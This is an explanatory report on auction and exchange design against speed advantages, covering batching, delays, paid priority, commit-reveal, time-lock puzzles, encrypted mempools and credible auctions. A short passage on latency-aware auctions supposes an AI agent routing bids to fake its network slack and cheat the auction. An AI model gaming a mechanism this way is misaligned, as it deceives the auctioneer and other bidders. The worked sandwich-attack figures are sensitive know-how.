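Speed still matters at the end of each batch. If news arrives when a fast trader can still get an order in and a slow one cannot, only the fast trader can take the stale offers. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster could use that advantage in every race under continuous trading, but with batches of 100 milliseconds, it can do so only when news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval.

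In *Transaction Ordering Auctions*, Schlegel (2023) works out how this affects bidding. The main example is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and extend in batches of transactions called blocks. Two bidders want to be first in the next block. Each values first place at a random amount between zero and $1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If *T* is the probability that a rival's bid makes the deadline, a bidder whose own bid is in time gains 1/2 − *T*/3 dollars on average. That is 17 cents if the rival is sure to be in time and 50 cents if the rival is sure to be late. A bidder who values first place at 80 cents bids 40 cents if the rival is sure to be in time, but only 18 cents if the rival has an even chance of missing the deadline.

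Schlegel concludes that bidders will spend on speed until their expected profit is zero, which would mean that batching saves nothing. The proof seems to contain a mistake. It applies a formula for the probability that a rival has at least a given speed to slow speeds, where the formula gives values greater than one. If the probability is capped at one, both bidders keep a profit. Both can react in time to news early in the batch without spending much, and extra speed is worth paying for only near the end. More bidders could still enter and compete that profit away, but they would do it partly by bidding higher, which is what the designer wants.

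An exchange also has to define what counts as arriving in time. *Libra* (Mavroudis and Melton, 2019) describes tricks that traders have used on existing exchanges. Some split an order into several network packets and sent all but the last one just before an economic announcement. They then sent the last packet if the news was good, or a corrupted one if it was bad, so that the order failed. Others sent three copies of each order through different entrances to the exchange, in case one was less busy. One trader shortened its messages by one character to save time.

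The first trick would also work at the end of a batch if the exchange timestamped an order by its first packet. Sending an order in triplicate would be worse in a batch than in a race, because the trader would get three entries in the draw unless the exchange removed duplicates. Closing each batch at a random moment makes it risky to wait until the last instant, although a faster trader can still wait longer than a slower one at the same risk.

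### What batching costs

No trades happen between auctions, so prices cannot reflect news until the next one. Aldridge describes a trade-off in which longer intervals let prices go out of date and shorter ones preserve more of the race to trade first. Estimates of the best interval range from the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest to a few seconds for a typical large American share in other work.

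The best evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange used batches for years. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between batches from 25 seconds to 5, and market quality improved overall. In 2020, it switched to continuous trading. A study that Aldridge cites found that shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the accuracy of large companies' prices changed little. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. These results therefore favor continuous trading if the aim is accurate prices, but not if it is to protect slow participants. Taiwan's 5-second batches were also fifty times as long as those Budish and colleagues have in mind, so we can't infer much from them about the drawbacks of such short batches.

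Batching can also fail to protect an offer that its owner cannot withdraw. On the Ethereum blockchain, many people trade with liquidity pools, which are programs that hold two currencies and quote a price by formula. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, and blocks are about 12 seconds apart. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) compared four such pools with the faster exchange Binance from June to August 2026. They calculate that repricing every second instead of every 12 would cut the expected price move a pool is exposed to by 84.5%. To get the same protection without speeding up, a seller would have to recognise and turn away at least 84.5% of the traders who know its price is stale, and an open pool cannot turn anybody away. Shorter intervals help the slow side here, but they also create more chances to exploit a stale price.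 In earlier simulations that the paper cites, one-second intervals raised the number of such trades between exchanges by 535%.

Few exchanges have chosen to batch orders, partly because doing so would reduce their revenue. Modern stock exchanges earn their money from data and speed rather than from trading fees, as the venture capital firm a16z crypto notes in its description of a talk by Budish. For example, trading firms pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's, and would pay less if being a microsecond faster gave them no advantage. Adadurov and colleagues give the same explanation for why established exchanges have not adopted batching.

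Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. Aldridge reports that a review by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found that 99.9% of orders in such auctions were tied to reference prices set elsewhere. Traders in these auctions avoid the race to act first, but it still takes place in the continuous market that supplies the prices.

### Delays and paid priority

IEX, an American stock exchange, responded to the race by delaying every incoming order by 350 microseconds instead of batching orders. If two traders race for the same offer, the delay holds both up equally and the same one still wins. The delay protects orders whose prices IEX itself adjusts to follow the rest of the market. IEX makes these adjustments without the delay, so it can usually update a stale price before an outside trader can exploit it.

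A second design delays only orders that accept somebody else's offer and lets cancellations through at once. With a delay of 3 milliseconds, the firm with the stale offer at $10.01 can cancel it in time if it reacts within 3 milliseconds of its fastest rival. This removes most of the gain from acting first, but it also gives firms time to back out when they notice a large buyer at work on other exchanges. Offers that investors see on the screen may then disappear when they try to accept them. In 2020, the American securities regulator rejected a plan by the exchange company Cboe for a four-millisecond delay of this kind because Cboe had not shown that the delay was free of unfair discrimination.

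Investors could also choose their own delay. In *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, Kuhle (2022) proposes letting investors set the time at which an exchange carries out their order, with the order hidden until then. The proposal is meant for large investors who split an order between two exchanges. In Kuhle's example, an investor in Albany sends orders to New York and Chicago, which take 51 and 103 milliseconds on average to arrive. A fast trader who sees the first order in one city can act in the other within 4 milliseconds. If the investor sends both orders at once, 96% of such trades are exposed to the fast trader. If both orders are set to execute 150 milliseconds after they are sent, more than 99% are carried out together.

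Kuhle presents this as an alternative to batching that adds to traders' choices instead of restricting them, but it solves a narrower problem. It stops others from front-running the second half of a split order (acting on it before it is carried out), though it does not protect a firm whose offer went stale because of outside news.

Paid priority accepts that some participants will go first and makes them pay the market for it. The best-known example is Timeboost, designed for Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for Ethereum more cheaply. In the original proposal, which Schlegel analyses, a fee *F* moves a transaction forward by

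*g* × *F* / (*F* + *c*),

where *g* is the largest possible boost and *c* sets the price. If *g* is 500 milliseconds and *c* is $1, a fee of $1 buys 250 milliseconds, $4 buys 400, and no fee buys the full 500. The network has to hold every transaction for 500 milliseconds in case a later one with a higher fee overtakes it. With comparable settings, Schlegel finds that this rule and a batch auction perform about equally well, both in the money they raise and in how often the bidder with the higher value goes first.

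The version that Arbitrum launched in April 2025 is simpler. Every minute, it auctions control of an express lane, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner's transactions go through at once, and all others wait 200 milliseconds. In *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025), Johnnatan Messias and Christof Ferreira Torres examined about 151,000 of these auctions and 11.5 million express-lane transactions from the first months. Two participants won more than 90% of the auctions. About 22% of the express-lane transactions failed, which suggests that traders still sent many attempts in the hope that one would succeed. Competition and revenue both declined over time.

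A second-price auction raises little money if only one or two bidders turn up. Even when the auction works well, selling priority only redirects spending on speed from cable and chip makers to the network, and the slow participant still goes last.

### Appointments and scalpers' bots

Slow participants matter most where the designer does not want to sell to the highest bidder. Many public offices, for example, give out free appointments for visas, passports or driving licences online, first come, first served. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Rustamdjan Hakimov, C.-Philipp Heller and colleagues, 2021) documents that scalpers in many countries book these slots and sell them.

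The office usually checks that the name on the booking matches the visitor's identity card, but scalpers use fast bots to get round this check. A bot books the slots under invented names as soon as they appear. When a customer pays, the bot cancels one booking and rebooks the slot in the customer's name before anyone else has time to notice that it is free. People who want an appointment find none on the website, so they buy from the scalper.

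The researchers propose collecting applications over a period, such as a day, and then assigning the slots by lottery. Cancelled slots go into the next draw. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 slots and a scalper adds 800 applications under false names. The scalper can expect to win about 80 of the slots. But if it cancels one to pass it on to a customer, the customer has the same chance of winning it in the next draw as any other applicant. The scalper therefore has nothing to sell and no reason to apply.

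In their model, scalping is profitable under the existing system if demand for slots is high enough, and scalpers stay away under the batch system. Laboratory experiments, in which some participants played scalpers and others played people who needed appointments, confirmed both predictions.

The result depends on the identity check, because without it scalpers could sell the slots they win. It also depends on scalpers wanting to make money. Somebody who only wanted to block the office could still flood the draw with false names, and in the example above 80 of the 100 slots would go unused that day. A lottery also ignores urgency, so a person who has to travel next week has the same chance as one who can wait until spring. The office can partly fix this by reserving some slots for urgent cases, but it then has to check whether people's claims of urgency are true.

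### When arrival time is itself a report

When goods become available one at a time and participants come and go, the seller has to rely on participants' claims about when they arrived and how long they can wait. Economists and computer scientists call the study of rules for this setting online mechanism design. Each participant reports its arrival *a*, its departure *d* and its value *v*.

Suppose a seller has one hour of computing time to sell today and another tomorrow. Bidder A values an hour at $90 and bidder B at $60, and either day suits both of them. Bidder C, who values an hour at $40, will arrive tomorrow. If the seller runs a second-price auction each day, A wins today and pays $60, and B wins tomorrow and pays $40. But if A stays away today, B wins today's hour for nothing, and A beats C tomorrow and pays $40. A therefore saves $20 by pretending to arrive a day late, even though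 each auction is strategy-proof on its own.

The seller can fix this by changing the payments. Each day, the hour still goes to the highest bidder who is present and has not yet won. When its stated stay ends, each winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won an hour during that stay. A pays $40, because if it had reported $41, it would have lost to B today but beaten C tomorrow. It would still pay $40 if it arrived a day late, so it gains nothing by waiting. B also pays $40.

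This works because the rule is monotonic. If a participant wins with the report (*a*, *d*, *v*), it also wins with any report that has an earlier or equal arrival, a later or equal departure and a value at least as high, as long as the other reports stay the same. MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues (2005), in *Online Auctions with Reusable Goods*, show how this condition makes lying about time useless:

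1. For given reports by the others, each stay has a price, which is the lowest value that wins with it. The participant's own stated value does not affect that price.
2. By monotonicity, a shorter stay never has a lower price than a longer one that contains it.
3. A participant who can only shorten its true stay therefore gets the best price by stating it truthfully.
4. At that price, an honest value wins exactly when winning is worth it, as in the ordinary second-price auction.

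The third step assumes that nobody can profit by claiming a longer stay than the true one. Without a safeguard, a bidder could. If A needed its results today, it would pay $60 for today's hour if it said so, but it could get the same hour for $40 by claiming that tomorrow would do. The seller can prevent this by running A's job today and handing over the results only at the end of the stated stay. A bidder that overstated its stay would then get its results too late to use, while one that can wait would lose nothing.

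A bidder that does not yet know it will need an hour cannot claim an early arrival. But software can achieve nearly the same effect by requesting an hour on every future day in case it needs one. The seller then has to make requests binding, so that bidders pay for speculative requests that win.

These rules remove the gain from lying about time, but a bidder who really arrives earlier can still benefit. They can also be wasteful, because the seller decides without knowing who will come later. Suppose bidder A values an hour at $90 on either day, and bidder B values one at $89 today only. The seller gives today's hour to A. If nobody else comes tomorrow, the total value is $90, whereas giving today's hour to B and tomorrow's to A would have produced $179. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that for jobs of one time slot each, the rule always achieves at least half the value possible with perfect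 foresight.

### Bidders at different distances

A single deadline is harder to set when some bidders are much further away than others, because waiting for the slowest bidder delays everyone, while closing earlier favours whoever is closest. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (Alqithami, 2026) considers this problem in auctions for communication links, where messages may take a fraction of a millisecond between neighbouring data centres, up to 47 milliseconds between satellites, and many minutes between planets.

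Alqithami's auction adjusts the bids rather than their arrival times. Each bid has a slack, *δ*, the time between the earliest moment it could arrive and the moment the auction closes. The auctioneer multiplies each bid by *e* to the power of −*λδ*, where *λ* sets how strongly slack reduces the bid. The highest adjusted bid wins, and the winner pays the least it could have bid and still won.

Suppose *λ* is 1 per second. A nearby bidder bids $90 with a slack of 100 milliseconds, and a distant one bids $85 with a slack of 20 milliseconds. The auctioneer reduces the bids to $81.44 and $83.32, so the distant bidder wins and pays $83.08. The nearby bidder valued the link at $5 more, so the adjustment makes the auction less efficient. Alqithami proves a limit on this loss. If *Δ* is the largest difference in slack between bidders, the winner's value is at least *e* to the power of −*λΔ* times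 the highest value. In this example, that is 92% of the highest value.

In simulations of a satellite network and the internet, the auction achieved more than 99% of the possible value, and bidders gained nothing measurable from a faster connection. It did worse in simulated deep-space networks with few bidders. Errors of up to 10 milliseconds in measuring the slack made little difference.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy covers only the bids. It assumes that the slacks come from infrastructure that everybody trusts. A bidder who could influence its own slack would have a reason to cheat, because it would get a smaller reduction by sending its bid later or routing it to seem further away. An agent that can choose among servers on several continents could try this in every auction, so the auctioneer would have to measure the delays itself, in a way the agent cannot affect.

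## Keeping bids secret until nobody can react to them

Batching gives little protection if a fast agent can read the other orders before the batch closes. On many blockchains anybody can read them, because transactions wait in a public pool, called the mempool, until somebody puts them into a block. A few seconds is plenty of time for software to respond.

Suppose a liquidity pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and its formula keeps the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. An agent sends an order to buy tokens for $2,500. That would raise the pool's dollars to $12,500 and lower its tokens to 80, so the agent expects 20 tokens. A faster agent sees the order and places one trade on either side of it:

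1. It buys first, also for $2,500, and gets the 20 tokens itself.
2. The victim's order goes through next. The pool now holds $15,000 and 66.67 tokens, so the victim gets only 13.33.
3. The faster agent sells its 20 tokens back to the pool for $3,462, a profit of $962 before fees.

Traders call this a sandwich attack. The victim can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept, but the attacker can read that too. If the order fails below 19 tokens, the attacker spends $289 on its first trade, which leaves the victim with exactly 19, and makes $154.

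A pending transaction is a small program, so an attacker who can see it can run it to find out what it will do, rather than having to predict it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that whoever orders the transactions can simulate as many combinations as they like and then insert the most profitable one. They expect the same behaviour from AI agents that coordinate through a mediator who can read their plans. *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026), a survey of profits made this way, lists a study that found $18.41 million of front-running gains in more than 11 million Ethereum blocks.

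### Commit and reveal

The simplest protection is the commitment scheme from the computing-time auction. Before the deadline, each bidder combines its bid with a random number and posts a hash of the two. After the deadline, it publishes the bid and the number. Only the bidder can reveal the bid behind its hash.

A rival may still be able to alter a commitment without opening it. In the Pedersen scheme, the commitment to a bid *m* is *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where ^ means "to the power of", *g* and *h* are public numbers and *r* is random. A rival that multiplies this by *g*^2 gets a valid commitment to a bid $2 higher without knowing the original bid. Once the first bidder reveals 90 and *r*, the rival reveals 92 and the same *r*. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, add digital signatures to prevent this. If the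 commitment uses a hash function instead, including the bidder's name in the input is enough in practice.

Bidders can also refuse to reveal their bids. Suppose the hour of computing time will cost the first bidder $60, and news that arrives after the deadline makes it worth either $100 or $40 to that bidder, with equal probability. A bidder who must buy gains $40 or loses $20, for an average gain of $10. A bidder who may stay silent reveals only after good news and gains $20 on average. The right to stay silent gives the bidder a free financial option, which is a right to trade without an obligation to, worth $10 in this example.

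A bond puts a price on this option. The bidder deposits an amount *B* in advance and forfeits it by not revealing. If revealing would cost the bidder *L*, silence pays only when *L* is greater than *B*, so the option is worth

E[max(*L* − *B*, 0)],

where E again stands for the average. With a bond of $8, the bidder still stays silent after bad news, but the option is worth only $6. With a bond of $20 or more, it is worth nothing. The designer therefore has to know the largest loss that revealing could cause. An auction with a maximum price has such a limit. For an order to trade something whose price can move without limit, a bond makes silence rarer but cannot rule it out.

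Silence is worth more to a bidder with several commitments. In a first-price auction, an agent with a value of $90 could commit to nine bids under different names, from $10 to $90 in steps of $10. It waits until the others have revealed, sees that the best rival bid is $60, and opens only its bid of $70. A bond of $5 on each commitment would cost it $40 for the eight it left closed and turn its gain of $20 into a loss of $20. (An auctioneer can use the same trick with fake bids, which is the case that Ferreira and Weinberg study.)

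The designer also has to decide what happens when a bidder never reveals their bid. If the auction waits, that bidder can hold it up forever. If it restarts, everyone who revealed a bid has disclosed their value for nothing. Ferreira and Weinberg count the missing bid as zero, fine the bidder who withheld it, and give the fine to the winner.

### Puzzles that take time to open

In 1996, the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a seal that opens without the sender's help. In their time-lock puzzle, the key to a message is the result of a calculation that takes a long time:

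1. The sender picks two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, keeps them secret and publishes their product *n*.
2. It picks a starting number *a* and a number of steps *T*, and computes the key *b* = *a*^(2^*T*) mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*.
3. It encrypts its order with *b* and publishes the result together with *n*, *a* and *T*.
4. Anyone who wants to read the order starts with *a* and squares it *T* times, taking the remainder after each step.

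The sender has a shortcut because it knows *p* and *q*. It computes *e* = 2^*T* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then *b* = *a*^*e* mod *n*. With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *a* = 2 and *T* = 10, for example, everybody else calculates 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16 in turn. The sender divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and computes the key directly as 2^4 = 16.

The scheme depends on the assumption that nobody can do the squarings in parallel without *p* and *q*. Each squaring starts from the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers should be no faster than one. Nobody has proved this, but nobody has found a practical way around it for large *n*.

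The assumption does not limit how fast a single computer can be. A computer that does a million squarings a second needs ten minutes to solve a puzzle of 600 million squarings. An opponent with hardware ten times faster solves it in one minute. If the market fixes the order of trades after five minutes, that opponent has four minutes to front-run everyone else. To keep a message secret from this opponent for ten minutes, the sender needs a puzzle of 6 billion squarings, which takes people with ordinary hardware 100 minutes to solve.

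Designers can misjudge how long a puzzle will take to solve. In 1999, Rivest published one that he expected to take 35 years, even allowing for faster computers. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. A team with specialised hardware needed about two months.

Somebody also has to solve each puzzle, so a thousand unopened orders require a thousand ten-minute calculations. Letting senders open their own orders, and solving the puzzles only for those who refuse, takes less computation. Senders who refuse can still delay the result, but they can no longer change it by staying silent.

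A verifiable delay function is a slow calculation whose result others can check quickly. In a version by the cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski, the checker picks a random prime *k* after the solver announces the result *b* = *a*^(2^*T*) mod *n*. The solver divides 2^*T* by *k* to get a quotient *s* and a remainder *r*, then sends the number *π* = *a*^*s* mod *n*. The checker confirms that *π*^*k* × *a*^*r* equals *b* mod *n*, which takes a fraction of a second. The equation holds for a correct result because *k* × *s* + *r* = 2^*T*.

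In this version, *p* and *q* must be unknown to everyone, because anyone who knew them could skip the wait. Such functions are useful for drawing lots, for instance among equal bids in a batch. If the draw depends on random numbers that participants submit, the last participant to submit could pick a number that makes it win. It can't do this if computing the winner takes longer than the time left to submit.

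Some delay functions replace squaring with a slower step, such as taking a fifth root in arithmetic with remainders. In *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024), Alex Biryukov, Ben Fisch and colleagues showed that parallel computing can speed up this step, contrary to the designers' assumption. The fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots, so an attacker can calculate the roots of many small primes in advance. Given a new number, the attacker tries a huge number of its multiples at once until one factors entirely into those primes, then combines the stored roots. The attack needs a very large number of processors, but it undermines MinRoot, a function that researchers had proposed for Ethereum.

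In practice, the attack does not work against repeated squaring with a large *n*. The main danger there is that somebody factors *n* and can then use the sender's shortcut. The widely used RSA encryption system also relies on factoring being hard. In December 2026 the head of the internet company Cloudflare warned that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography could be in jeopardy, according to The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026). American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A ten-minute puzzle could still be secure if factoring *n* takes a week, provided that each sender uses new primes. Hash-based commitments don't depend on factoring or elliptic curves.

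### A committee that opens everything together

Threshold encryption divides the key among a committee, so that any *k* of its *N* members can open a message together and fewer than *k* learn nothing. For *k* = 2, the key can be hidden in a straight line. Suppose the key is 90 and the line is *y* = 90 + 7*x*. The members receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 97, 104 and 111. Any two of them can draw the line and read off 90 at *x* = 0, but one member alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use arithmetic with remainders so that a single share reveals nothing about the key, and for larger *k* they replace the line with a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

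Sealing orders in this way takes four steps:

1. The committee members create one public key and keep a secret share each.
2. Senders encrypt their orders with the public key and post them.
3. The network fixes the sequence of the encrypted orders.
4. Each member uses its share to produce a partial decryption, and anyone can combine *k* of these to read the orders. The members never have to put the key itself together.

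The sender is no longer needed after the second step, so it cannot back out, and nobody has to solve a puzzle. But the scheme now depends on the committee. If *f* members are dishonest, they can read orders early when *f* is at least *k*, and block the opening when fewer than *k* honest members remain. Preventing both requires *f* ≤ *k* − 1 and *f* ≤ *N* − *k*. Adding these inequalities gives 2*f* ≤ *N* − 1, so more than half of the members have to be honest. With 100 members and a threshold of 51, the scheme tolerates 49 dishonest ones. With a threshold of 67, it takes 67 dishonest members to read orders early, but only 34 to block the opening. Many blockchains already assume that over two-thirds of their validators (the computers that agree on new blocks) are honest, so a committee of validators can use the higher threshold.

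The members may not be independent, since one company may run many validators. They also have a financial reason to collude. If reading orders early earns $154 per order, as in the milder sandwich attack, a thousand orders a day would earn $154,000, or about $2,300 for each of 67 members.

Such collusion may leave no trace. Members who decrypt early exchange their partial results in private, and the encrypted order looks the same afterwards, so outsiders see only a trader who is often lucky. A bond is of little use because nobody can show that the members broke the rule, whereas a validator that signs two conflicting blocks produces two signatures that anyone can present as proof. *Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026), a proposal for ordering transactions fairly, lists decryption incentives, concentration among validators and collusion as conditions for the security of encrypted pools, alongside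 the cryptography.

The survey of extractable value mentions a partial remedy called traitor tracing. If colluding members build a tool that decrypts orders, an investigator who obtains it can test it to identify whose shares it contains. Members who use such a tool only among themselves are much harder to catch.

Some designs also reveal too much. In one that *SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026) describes, senders encrypt their orders for a particular block, and the key that the committee releases for that block can also expose orders that did not fit into it. Newer schemes open only the chosen batch. They also let each committee member send one short message for the whole batch, so 100 members opening 1,000 orders need 100 messages instead of 100,000. Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens*, traces this development and finds that recent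 schemes also don't need a joint ceremony to create the key.

Many threshold schemes use elliptic curves with an extra structure called a pairing. After the December warnings, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation suggested that these curves are more vulnerable than ordinary ones, though he called his remarks speculative guesses. A committee's public key would be a more attractive target than a single sender's puzzle, because it stays in use longer and protects everyone's orders.

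### Encrypted pools on working networks

Aptos, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum, launched an optional encrypted pool on its main network in October 2026. According to *Aptos launches encrypted mempool to curb MEV on mainnet* (Brooks, 2026), the pool hides transactions until their order is final, but it adds fees and delay and raises some security concerns.

Ethereum has no encrypted pool of its own, but it has a detailed design for one. In *EIP-8184*, Elowsson, Florentine and Ma (2026) propose LUCID, which lets the sender choose the encryption scheme. They argue that no known scheme yet meets all of Ethereum's needs, which include small keys, no trusted setup and a path to safety against quantum computers. The sender posts an encrypted order with a public ticket that pays for it. After a block commits to the order, the key is released by either the sender or a "key publisher" the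 sender has chosen, such as a threshold committee. The order runs at the start of the next block.

Whoever holds the key can still refuse to release it, so LUCID includes a kind of bond. Senders offer a fee for an early position, and those who offer more go first. If the order opens on time, the sender gets back 127/128 of the fee, so a $12.80 fee ends up costing 10 cents. Otherwise, the sender loses the whole fee.

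The fee has to deter attackers from using unopened orders as signals. Suppose an attacker owns the four commitments just ahead of a victim's order. It waits until the victim's key is public, then decides which of its first three orders to open. These choices give eight possible patterns, and the attacker can write its fourth order in advance to make a different trade for each. In general, *m* commitments give it 2^(*m* − 1) patterns. If the best pattern requires leaving two orders closed, the attacker loses $25.60 in fees. A victim can also limit how many commitments may run before its own order, but it may then have to offer a higher fee to get a place.

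LUCID is unlikely to arrive soon. Its supporters wanted it to be the main feature of Hegotá, an Ethereum upgrade, but developers chose FOCIL, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026). FOCIL makes it harder for blocks to leave out valid transactions. The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) reports that FOCIL's backers withdrew it on 3 December 2026 to free up time for work on new cryptography. The LUCID draft builds on FOCIL, although Elowsson and colleagues write that a first version could work without it.

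Encryption also prevents some useful reactions. When a large trade distorts a price, other traders compete to correct it, and some systems auction the right to do so and return part of the proceeds to the original trader. Passerat-Palmbach concludes that all current proposals for encrypted pools would suppress these auctions within the same block. He works at Flashbots, a company that develops such auctions, but his objection follows from the design, since nobody can bid to react to an order they cannot read.

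### When the builder of a block can back out

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will let block builders withhold whole blocks in the same way. Builders are specialised firms that assemble most blocks and bid to have them included. The validator whose turn it is to propose a block accepts the highest bid after seeing only a short summary of the contents. At present, an intermediary called a relay holds the full block and publishes it, so the builder cannot back out. Under Glamsterdam, the builder will publish the contents itself, some seconds after the validator has committed to them.

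*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) explains how a builder could profit by withholding data from its own block. The builder puts a trade with a liquidity pool into the block and watches the price on a faster exchange for about eight more seconds. If the price moves against the trade, the builder holds back some of the block's data. The network then treats the block as empty, and the trade never happens. The builder owes its bid whether or not it withholds the data, so the bid doesn't work as a bond.

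For example, the builder Titan was 0.058 ether (Ethereum's currency) ahead at the start of a block it produced in February 2025. It would have been making a loss after 3.5 seconds and was 0.064 ether behind after eight. Across 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025, builders would have gained by backing out of 0.82%, rising to as much as 6% on the most volatile days. For one very small builder that relied heavily on such trades, the figure was 23%. These figures may be too low, because builders could not back out at the time and would probably have made riskier trades if they could.

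The researchers also estimated how much shorter windows and penalties would help.

| Change | Reduction in cases where backing out pays |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds instead of 8 | over 33% |
| 4 seconds instead of 8 | over 50% |
| 2 seconds instead of 8 | over 77% |
| Penalty of 0.075 ether | about 75% |
| Penalty of 0.15 ether | 83% |
| Penalty of 0.5 ether | 87% |

Shorter windows leave less time to spread data across the network, which is one of the upgrade's main purposes. Penalties require builders to hold more capital and also punish builders whose data is late by accident. In the simulation, a penalty that rises after each empty block and falls otherwise worked about as well as a fixed penalty of 0.5 ether and averaged 0.104 ether.

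Encrypted pools could make this problem worse. A builder that backs out loses everything else it would have earned from the block, including profits from reacting to other people's trades. If encryption removes those profits, the builder has less to lose by backing out.

Glamsterdam has been running on one Ethereum test network since October 2026 and is due to reach another on 15 December, but The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) gives no date for the main network. In *An MEV Perspective on Glamsterdam*, Flashbots expects bypassing the relays to help the market on balance, but calls the builder's option a major risk.

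### What a sealed order still shows

Encryption hides what a message contains, but not that somebody sent it. In a first-price auction, the number of commitments alone is useful to a bidder. If values are spread evenly between zero and a known maximum, a bidder who values the hour at $90 should bid $60 against two rivals but only $45 against one. An agent that expected two rivals but counts only one commitment before posting its own can save $15. In a second-price auction, the count would not change its best bid.

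The timing of an order can reveal just as much. If a fund's agent always sells after a disappointing sales report, and it submits a sealed order two seconds after such a report, rivals can guess that it is an order to sell. They cannot get ahead of it on that exchange, where the sequence is already fixed, but they can sell on another exchange.

Payments can also reveal information. A bidder who deposits exactly $90 to guarantee a $90 bid has revealed the bid, so the seller should ask everyone for the same deposit, say $100. In LUCID, the ticket shows who pays, the fees on offer, the key publisher and the maximum amount of computing the order may use. That maximum must match the hidden order's own limit, so it can hint at the type of order, since a trade through several pools needs more computing than a simple payment. The length of the encrypted message is also visible. The hidden order can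 come from a different account than the one that pays for the ticket, which conceals the sender until the key is published, unless earlier payments link the two accounts.

Senders can hide more by padding their messages to a standard length and sending dummy orders at regular intervals. With a block every 12 seconds, an agent that posts one sealed order per block sends 7,200 a day. Rivals can't tell which are real, but the agent pays fees on all of them, even if it makes only three trades.

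## Stopping the operator from cheating

Sealing the bids keeps rivals from reacting to them, but in many auctions an operator opens the bids in private and announces the result. So a seller who runs the computing-time auction can still add the fake bid of $89 that raises the winner's price from $60. The winner can't tell, because a real rival might have bid $89, and the other two bidders learn only that they lost.

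Human auctioneers manipulate auctions too. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, report that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids. They also quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2023, and Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, read the case as accusing the company of manipulating advertising auctions that it ran.

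*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an operator could gain in markets where AI agents buy bundles of computing services. In test cases where capacity was scarce, fake bids brought the operator 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market produced. The right buyers still got the services, so the fake bids only moved money. But the estimate assumes that buyers keep bidding honestly, and a bidder who expects to pay just under its own bid is effectively in a first-price auction and should bid less than the services are worth to it.

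### Two properties out of three

A mechanism is credible if its operator cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single participant could detect. Akbarpour and Li call a deviation safe if, for each bidder, some set of rival bids would have led to everything that bidder sees had the operator followed the rules. Charging the $90 bidder $89 is safe because a rival could have bid $89, but charging $91 is not, because no rival bid could explain that price. If bidders share what they saw, the operator has fewer ways to cheat undetected, but it can still claim that the $89 bid came from someone outside the conversation.

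Akbarpour and Li look for credible auctions among those that earn the seller the most on average. These auctions have a reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item. If bidders' values are spread evenly between zero and $100, a single buyer accepts a price of *p* dollars with probability (100 − *p*)/100. The seller then earns *p*(100 − *p*)/100 dollars on average, which is highest when *p* is 50. The best reserve is $50 for any number of bidders.

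If only the winner pays, and the bidders' values are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, an auction can have any two of these properties, but not all three: static (each bidder sends just one message), strategy-proof and credible.

- The first-price auction is static and credible. The winner owes exactly what it bid, so it would notice any higher charge. But bidders have to guess how far below their value to bid.
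- The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof, but the operator can invent the second-highest bid.
- The rising-clock auction is strategy-proof and credible, but it takes many rounds.

The clock is credible because the operator has to name a price before it knows what the winner would pay. When the $60 bidder drops out, the operator could pretend that somebody else is still bidding, but it knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between $60 and $100. If it asks for $70, that bidder leaves for good one time in four, and average revenue falls from $60 to $52.50.

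The argument depends on the reserve, because an operator that has promised too low a reserve still has a reason to cheat. If the operator started the clock at zero and the last rival dropped out at $20, asking the remaining bidder for $50 would raise average revenue from $20 to $31.25.

Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg (2022), in *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions*, work out how long the clock takes. The average number of rounds is a fixed number plus the number of steps needed to cover the average rise in price above the reserve. With three bidders and a $50 reserve, the average rise is $9.38, which takes about 940 one-cent steps. Advertising auctions have to finish before a web page loads, so they cannot run such a clock. According to Ferreira and Weinberg, major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price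 auctions because their customers wanted transparency, and so gave up strategy-proofness.

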